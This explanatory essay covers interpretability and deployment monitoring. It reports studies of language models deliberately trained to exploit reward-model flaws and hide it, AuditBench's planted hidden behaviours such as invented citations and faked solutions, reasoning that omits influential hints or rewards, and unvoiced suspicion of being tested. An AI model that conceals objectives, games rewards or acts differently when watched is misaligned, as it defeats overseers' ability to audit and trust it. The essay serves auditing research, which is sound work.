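A network's neurons produce numbers called activations for every input. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not a natural unit to study, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They named each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. An investigator can read the list of features active for a faulty output, but the dictionary may have no entry for the concept that caused the fault.

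A newer method produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the researchers measure success with this formula:

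variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The pairs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Nothing in the training rewards true statements, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

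Anthropic used the method on a real fault in early training versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such prompt, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", which had looked like the obvious trigger, and the model still answered in Russian when Anthropic replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began to write in it.

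Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The model would then have learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. They searched the training data and found examples like this. The descriptions helped them decide what to look for, but they needed the provenance record to confirm the cause. They do not report how long the search took or compare it with a search by engineers who lacked the descriptions. Russian answers to English prompts are a fairly strong hint of a translation error in the data, so an experienced engineer might have looked for one anyway.

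### The 2025 auditing game

A planted fault makes a fairer test because the organisers know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave four teams a language model with a secret objective. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers wrote documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in such programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents, then taught it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

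Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which kind of access mattered.

Later experiments suggest that much of the success came from the training data. Researchers at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the faulty model's own data but failed with one trained on data that left out the fictitious documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents. If so, it served much the same purpose as a provenance record.

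They repeated the test with their own method, which they trained on general text. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, acted as the investigator, with different tools in different runs. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the written descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
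| Only the first stage, which held the fictitious documents | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |
| All stages | Agents found the root cause more often |

Agents with all the training data assumed that the fault came from the later stages and searched mainly there, and they did worse than agents with data from only the first stage. Agents limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. In this experiment, reading the model's internals made up for missing records and helped agents choose where to look in a large archive, but it added nothing when the right record was easy to find.

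The descriptions helped agents find the common cause of the bad habits, but not more of the individual habits. They worked because the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant concept. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. An investigator facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to read.

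### Testing many tools on 56 models

One planted objective is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers trained each behaviour into the language model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess. These combinations gave 56 faulty versions of the model, each with one hidden behaviour.

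The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the faulty model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for every model and set-up.

| Set-up | Reads or changes the model's internals | Success rate |
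|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Model must continue an answer whose opening a helper has written | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a standard automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

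The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but the investigator had to control the exact text that the model continued, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The helper also made a difference, because when the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used raw text completion, it never did so.

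The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and on these no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

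The effect on an individual model can be much larger than the average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because it got ideas for questions from features about regulation. If every run is an independent attempt, the expected number of runs needed for a success falls from 16 to 2, although one success with chat alone is too few to give a precise ratio. But with two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so an investigator would have saved even more time without looking at the model's internals.

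More information sometimes made the agent worse at diagnosis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with altered activations often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent followed these false leads. For a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never worked out what it meant. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, might have done so, and the results may therefore understate what these tools can do.

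A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural fault, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. But an agent in these tests starts with no symptom, whereas an engineer investigating a complaint usually has at least one bad output to replay. Even when the agent succeeds, someone still has to check its ten guesses.

### Why single neurons now look more readable

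In 2026 several groups argued that single neurons are clear enough to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing part of a model's computation takes no more neurons than learned features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that early audits of the model Qwen3-32B suggested about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

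One neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took this as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

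In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Anthropic published separate evidence the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In one model, a neuron added the token "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

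An investigator could have a good label for every active neuron and still not know how they combined to produce a wrong answer. Even after Tigges and colleagues switched off the weak activations, 320 neurons in each layer remained active for every token. inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. AI agents can read lists of active neurons much faster than people can, so the obstacle may turn out to be the amount of computation required.

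None of these results measures diagnosis time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest. It compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had introduced. The comparison works only if somebody has kept the earlier version, so explaining the model from its internals again depends on a provenance record.

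In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually check these methods by asking questions that the model should no longer be able to answer. The study found that most of the methods it tested seem to hide the knowledge instead, and that examining the model's neurons helps show how. Access to internals may therefore be as useful for checking a fix as for finding the cause, particularly when a failed repair and a successful one look the same from outside.

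The large laboratories are moving towards such practical uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. More real investigations should follow, and if the teams log their hours, they could provide the missing evidence on how long diagnosis takes.

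### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. It is the easiest internal account to use, because an operator can store it in the run record and anyone can read it. It is also part of the computation, since the model computes each new word partly from the earlier ones. But the model also computes a great deal between one word and the next, and none of that has to appear in the text.

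Researchers can measure what a model's written reasoning leaves out by planting a hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

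With omission rates this high, silence is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint in the prompt caused a wrong answer. The model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it matters and never when it doesn't. If the reasoning contains no mention of the hint, the probability that it was the cause falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Rerunning the prompt without the hint would be far more informative.

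Newer models also leave out what influenced their answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in descriptions of the model's activations. To check these descriptions, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in one of them, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had a smaller effect. The researchers thus had an explanation and an experiment that supported it, neither of which they could have got from the model's text.

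Models can also suspect that they are being tested without writing it down. In the same study, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of test conversations with Opus 4.6, compared with 4% of ordinary programming sessions. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never voiced its suspicion. The percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as reading 50 tokens per conversation, and in one test the descriptions caught less suspicion than the model openly expressed. Unspoken suspicion still matters for replay, because a model that recognises an artificial prompt may behave differently from the way it did with a customer, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

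The gap may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. One possible reason is that a language model can report on only a small working memory, while other processing runs outside it, according to research summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*.

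Written reasoning remains a good source of leads. If Claude writes that it trusted an out-of-date document, the engineer can remove the document and rerun the task within minutes. But in the Claude Code case from 2026, the turns in which Claude invented details contained no reasoning, so the engineer had no such leads for explaining those errors.

### Readable models or tested reliability

One answer to unreliable explanations is to stop using opaque models for important decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin says an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always agreed with the black box could replace it. Engineers who rely on such an explanation also have to debug both it and the model. With an interpretable model, such as a short scoring formula, they can read the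 actual rule that produced the decision.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate, as *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) accepts, and this is the usual objection to them. Rudin replies that the difference is often negligible for data such as criminal records or laboratory values, where each column already means something. People who spend time understanding a readable model can even make it more accurate, because they notice and correct errors in the data.

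Rudin's position is harder to defend for images. Her group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, so a user can see which example a decision is based on. In the braking car, such a network might match the reflection with a stored image of a pedestrian in a dark coat. That would be a useful clue, and the manufacturer could delete the example, but the investigator would still not know which similarities led to the match.

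The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still use lithium without a settled account of its mechanism. Many convincing medical theories have also led to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that careful testing is what justifies using a treatment or an AI system, provided that people use the system only for the task and the kind of patients it was tested on. London adds that a readable model can create false confidence, since people easily mistake the associations in its rules for causes.

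Rudin's best reply is that readable models make faults easier to diagnose after testing. A trial might show that a diagnostic model is wrong for 4% of patients without showing which patients are at risk or what would make the rate rise. If errors increase after a hospital changes its scanners, staff can check which inputs and rules have changed in a readable model, whereas an opaque one requires a comparison across thousands of cases.

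London can answer that patients can be kept safe before anyone finds the cause of a fault. Regulators withdraw or restrict a drug with unexplained side effects, and a hospital can do the same with a model until it passes new tests. As with switching off automatic braking, the model's benefit is lost in the meantime. London's position is therefore strongest where a good substitute exists, such as a radiologist with time to read the scans. Rudin's is strongest where a short formula, whose faults are faster to diagnose, performs nearly as well as the opaque model.

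### How opaque human decisions are

London's argument also applies to doctors. Nobody can read a radiologist's reasoning from the activity of brain cells either, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the study of neural networks with neuroscientists' efforts to explain human behaviour. People can explain their decisions, but their explanations are not always true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. This omission closely resembles language models' failure to mention hints in their reasoning.

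It would be unfair, then, to demand a complete internal account from a machine while accepting a plausible story from a person, but investigators have a good deal of other evidence about people. They know roughly what drivers can see, how quickly they react and which mistakes they tend to make. A driver who brakes for a reflection will not also brake for an arrangement of pixels that no human would notice. Investigators can use what they know about other drivers to help explain this one, but what they learn from one neural network may not help much with the next.

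With a stored network and a stored image, an investigator can replay the moment of an accident a thousand times with different lights in minutes. This is impossible with a human driver, who cannot be put back on the same road at dusk with no memory of the accident. If the manufacturer keeps neither the network nor the image, the system's reasons are as hidden as a person's, and the manufacturer can neither question it nor rerun its decision. Every car in the fleet also has the same network, so a fault can cause collisions wherever the cars meet the same kind of reflection, whereas a bad habit would be limited to one driver.

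## Monitoring robustness while a system is in use

Robustness monitoring means checking that a system still performs acceptably as conditions change during use. Investigators need this because they can only diagnose faults that somebody has noticed. A model that passed every test before release may get worse later if, for example, a hospital buys new scanners or a car maker starts selling in a wetter country. These changes are called distribution shifts, which occur when a system's inputs, or the relationship between inputs and correct answers, differ from those in its training data.

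Machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). A pedestrian detector given a photograph of an unfamiliar wet road still returns a number between 0 and 1, and nobody can tell from that number alone that it is wrong.

### What a monitor can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New scanners, missing values, different patients | A change in the right answers for the same inputs |
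| Outputs | A jump in how often the model reports something | New errors that cancel out, such as one extra false alarm for each extra miss |
| Confidence scores | Cases close to the model's decision boundary | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| Internal activations | Changes that leave the outputs the same | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Later outcomes | Actual errors | Recent errors, and errors that nobody records |

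Hospitals can measure a model's accuracy directly only by comparing its predictions with patient outcomes, which they often don't have. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect signals may miss changes that matter to patients.

Monitors also raise alarms about changes that don't matter. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that the Israeli health provider Clalit uses to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitor detected a shift in the recorded values of LDH, an enzyme measured in blood tests. Whether the shift mattered depended on how the model used LDH, which the alarm alone could not show. Researchers therefore reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. They concluded that a similar change in an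 input the model relied on more heavily could have affected its predictions.

### Detecting a shift step by step

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of detecting a shift without knowing any right answers. The approach that performed best in their tests on small images used the outputs of an already trained classifier:

1. Take n images that played no part in training, run the model on them and store its scores. A model with K classes gives K scores per image.
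2. Run the same model on n recent images and store those scores too.
3. For each class, calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|. Here F(z) is the share of scores at or below z, and the maximum is over all values of z.
4. For each class, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts.

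Dividing by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, is one way to set the stricter significance level that many simultaneous tests require.

Suppose a chest X-ray program scores ten possible findings, and the hospital compares 1,000 old images with 1,000 new ones. Among the old images, 70% had a score of 0.2 or less for an enlarged heart, but only 58% of the new ones do. If the gap is no wider at any other score, Z is 0.12. With α at 5%, the alarm goes off when Z exceeds roughly

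√(ln(2K/α) ÷ n) = √(ln 400 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.077

so the hospital gets an alarm. It does not learn whether more patients have enlarged hearts, whether a new scanner makes hearts look bigger, or whether the program is now wrong more often.

The same method works on other signals. *MAGDiff* (2023) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a network's internal activations. *AEGIS*, a system for supervising medical AI models that keep changing after release, uses the test with the Bonferroni correction to score drift in a sepsis model.

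Large services get too many alarms. With 100,000 images in each set, a gap of 0.008 is enough to trigger one, and a hospital's mix of patients changes by that much all the time. Some shifts even improve accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model on 14 datasets with known shifts. On one of them, a set of US census records, the model was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women's records than on the men's records that served as the reference.

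### Why unlabelled data cannot show accuracy

A label is the right answer for a case. Unlabelled data alone is not enough to work out a model's accuracy, because two situations can produce exactly the same inputs and outputs but have different right answers.

In a hypothetical hospital, a model predicts an infection whenever a blood marker is high. When the hospital tested the model on 1,000 patients, 200 had a high marker. A year later, 400 out of 1,000 do. One possible reason is an epidemic. More patients are infected, but the marker is still high in 80% of infected patients and about 13% of the others. The other possible reason is that local doctors have started referring more people with a high marker, whatever its cause. In that case, the infection rate is still 40% among patients with a high marker and 2.5% among the rest.

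| Patients per 1,000 | Original test | Epidemic | New referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker, infected (model right) | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| High marker, not infected (model wrong) | 120 | 80 | 240 |
| Low marker, infected (model wrong) | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Low marker, not infected (model right) | 780 | 520 | 585 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 84% | 74.5% |

The model flags 400 patients in both cases, with identical confidence scores and internal activations, because it computes all of these from the inputs. Even someone with a complete account of the model's internals could not tell which case had occurred, because the difference lies in the patients.

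Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an operator knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs. The operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these facts, together with some assumption about the shift, leave exactly one possible p(y|x) for the new data, where p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer for input x. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In their example, as in the hospital's, a method that is right when only the mix of inputs has changed is wrong when only the frequency of each answer has changed, and vice versa.

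Estimates can still be useful when the assumption behind them is reasonable. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method. If a model is 90% accurate in testing, the operator finds the confidence level that 10% of the test cases fall below. If 16% of new cases fall below that level, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Across many image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. In the invented hospital, the method would give the same estimate for the epidemic and the new referrals, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

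Researchers have since tried to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and others that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The second model's estimates may also fail when the data change.

### Waiting for the right answers

Collecting labels avoids these assumptions but takes time. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. To detect the fall, staff need about 2,200 labelled cases from before it and the same number from after it, according to the sample-size formula used earlier to compare error rates, with the same tolerances. At 50 labels a day, collecting the second set takes 44 days. If the model predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days, the last labels arrive 30 days later, for a total delay of about 74 days. A model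 that handles 500 cases a day makes 10 extra errors a day, or about 740 over that time.

A hospital with years of labelled results already knows the old accuracy precisely, so it needs only about 1,030 new cases. It could also pay for more labels. At 200 a day, it would collect 2,200 in 11 days, but the 30-day wait for outcomes would still bring the total to 41 days. Better logs or an internal account can't shorten that wait, because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

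Some statistical methods need even more data because they assume less. *When to Trust a PFN* uses a bound that holds for any fixed classifier. Under this bound, a drop must exceed about 4.8 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise with 1,280 labelled cases. By the same calculation, detecting a two-point drop requires about 7,500 cases.

The period over which a monitor averages performance also affects how quickly it shows a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's average loss since monitoring began, and aims to detect harmful shifts quickly while limiting false alarms. An average over the whole period responds slowly to recent changes. If a model has been 95% accurate for 300 days, then 93% accurate for 44, its overall accuracy is still 94.7%. An average over recent weeks reacts faster but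 is noisier.

When labels are scarce, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that operators train a second classifier to tell recent cases from old ones, then ask experts to label the recent cases that look least like the old ones. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. Staff can use this check to decide early whether the shift is a concern, but not to estimate overall accuracy, because the cases are deliberately unusual.

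Outcomes can also be misleading. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a spurious cue that a model has learned to rely on. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network can then detect pneumonia fairly well by recognising images from that machine. If another hospital uses portable machines for everyone, the same network will report pneumonia in healthy people there. Differences between hospitals are a known problem. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan et al., 2025) cites a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and others of a pneumonia detector whose performance varied across X-rays from different sources.

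Underspecification occurs when the training data and tests leave more than one rule possible. For example, engineers might train two networks to detect pedestrians, using the same pictures but different random starting weights, and both might score 95%. One might have learned to respond to the shape of legs and the other to any dark upright shape, yet they could behave alike until they are used on a wet evening. Nobody can read the difference from the weights, so it goes unnoticed until it causes errors.

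Even then, the fault may take a long time to show up in the overall figures. Suppose 1% of a network's images show wet roads at dusk, and a shortcut reduces its accuracy on these from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.5%. Detecting that takes about 31,000 labelled images from each period, or more than 600 days at 50 a day. An engineer who already suspected a problem with these images would need only a dozen or so, which ordinary labelling would supply in about 24 days. An internal account that revealed the shortcut would show which group of cases to check, and so speed up detection as well as diagnosis. Without one, the engineer can track many groups separately, but again needs a stricter threshold for each.

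A monitor can use underspecification, the fact that many different models fit the same training data, to warn of possible failures. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that replaces a network's last layer with a range of possible last layers consistent with the training data. D3M draws many of these, runs them on new cases and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rate on held-out old cases.

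Nguyen and colleagues compared monitors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of trials in which each monitor detected the problem from 50 unlabelled cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| What the monitor compares | Heart patients at other hospitals | A newly collected set of everyday photos | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | 46% | 12% | 87% |
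| Internal features | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Disagreement, with retraining (Detectron) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Disagreement, without retraining (D3M) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photos, monitoring the outputs was hardly better than raising alarms at random, and monitoring internal features was no better at all. Access to a network's internals therefore does not guarantee earlier detection. Monitoring disagreement worked much better, but D3M's results on the heart data varied widely between runs, and Detectron needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. D3M's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift, as Garg and colleagues proved they must. D3M's variants share every layer except the last, so if the earlier layers respond only to a shortcut, the variants may all make the same mistake and agree.

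### Sepsis alerts and hospital drift

In 2018, the medical software company Epic released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but several outside evaluations then found that it performed poorly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason may have been its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well by flagging cases doctors have already noticed. The model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum whose inputs and weights an expert can read, so the problem was not opacity in the strict sense. But the model was proprietary, and many hospitals adopt such tools without testing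 them on their own patients.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Each had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the models differed slightly, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

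Monitoring results also depend on the measure used. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its performance was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. By the second method, only 4% of its positive predictions were correct. On a dashboard that tracks only the first figure, the model could appear to work well while nurses learn to ignore its alerts.

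Subasri and colleagues in Toronto ran one of the largest recent tests of monitoring without labels. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to simulate the use of a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their monitor compared the model's outputs over time. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) it ran, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage). After the BNP change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with neurodevelopmental disorders. The monitor found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

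Pooling data from several hospitals can hide a change at one of them. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) used real breast scans to simulate a system serving several hospitals. Separate monitors for each hospital scored 1.4–10.3% higher than a central one on F1, which combines the share of real shifts a monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Where hospitals had no reference data of their own, the best scheme had an F1 score of 74.3%, so it still made many mistakes.

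Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitor for two commercial chest X-ray programs at two British hospital trusts, using past X-rays. At the first trust, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and 90% of those had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images. A threshold set this way will flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, so the total of 78 means little. The programs' outputs were mostly stable. Four findings set off drift alarms, but the researchers ran many charts, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

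The monitor also tracked how often human readers accepted the programs' results. At the second trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have come to trust the programs too much, or they may have learned when the programs were reliable. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no correct answers to check the results against.

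The researchers could not check the second trust's images or outputs for drift because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and their data extraction came later. A longer retention period would have preserved the records.

### Taking the radiologist out

At present, a radiologist's report also serves as a check on the AI. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting software report X-rays that it considers normal without human involvement. The company Oxipit already has European certification for such a product, but UK rules still require a human to sign off each report. The idea is attractive because the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. According to RSNA News, software in a Danish study led by Plesner could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant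 errors than the current standard.

Removing the radiologist may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to find. Hospitals now audit discrepancies between readers, and Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible when software is the only reader. They doubt that adverse event reports would make up for the loss of these audits, since staff file so few of them for medical devices. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

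A recent trial makes it possible to estimate how many re-readings this would take. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program silently for a year at five British hospital sites and compared its results with the radiologists' reports. The program classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses, about 1 for every 400 X-rays classified as normal.

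Suppose the same sites let the program report these X-rays without a radiologist, and radiologists re-read a random one in ten. They would re-read about 1,240 a year and find about three significant misses. If a software update doubled the miss rate to 1 in 200, detecting the change would take about 9,400 re-readings by the sample-size formula, or seven and a half years. Detecting a tenfold rise would take about 420 re-readings, or four months. The formula is rough for such rare events, but it shows that a modest amount of random re-reading can catch a very large rise in misses and will probably not catch a gradual one. A single re-reader might also overlook some misses, because most of the findings missed in the trial were subtle or overlapping.

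Rerunning the program on a fixed set of old X-rays would be cheaper and can reveal that an update has broken something. But if the program hasn't changed, the results will be the same every time, even if the patients are now quite different. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI programs that grade the output of other medical AI, and recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including some that the grader rejected.

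### When counting failures is enough

Operators can often detect a fault without knowing its cause. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, runs 17 of its own image-processing programs more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly number of runs fell to zero for two of them. A routine email listing the counts alerted the team, which did not need to understand either model to see that both had stopped running. The team then found that scanner staff had renamed a type of image, so the routing software no longer sent it to one of the programs. Changes to the technical infrastructure had cut off the other.

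Counting wrong answers can work just as well when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. A delivery company that predicts whether parcels will arrive on time learns within a day or two whether each prediction was right. At 10,000 deliveries a day, it takes a little over five hours to collect the 2,200 cases needed to notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%. The company can tolerate a few hundred late parcels and return to an earlier model while engineers look for the cause. An internal account of the model's decisions would hardly speed up detection here.

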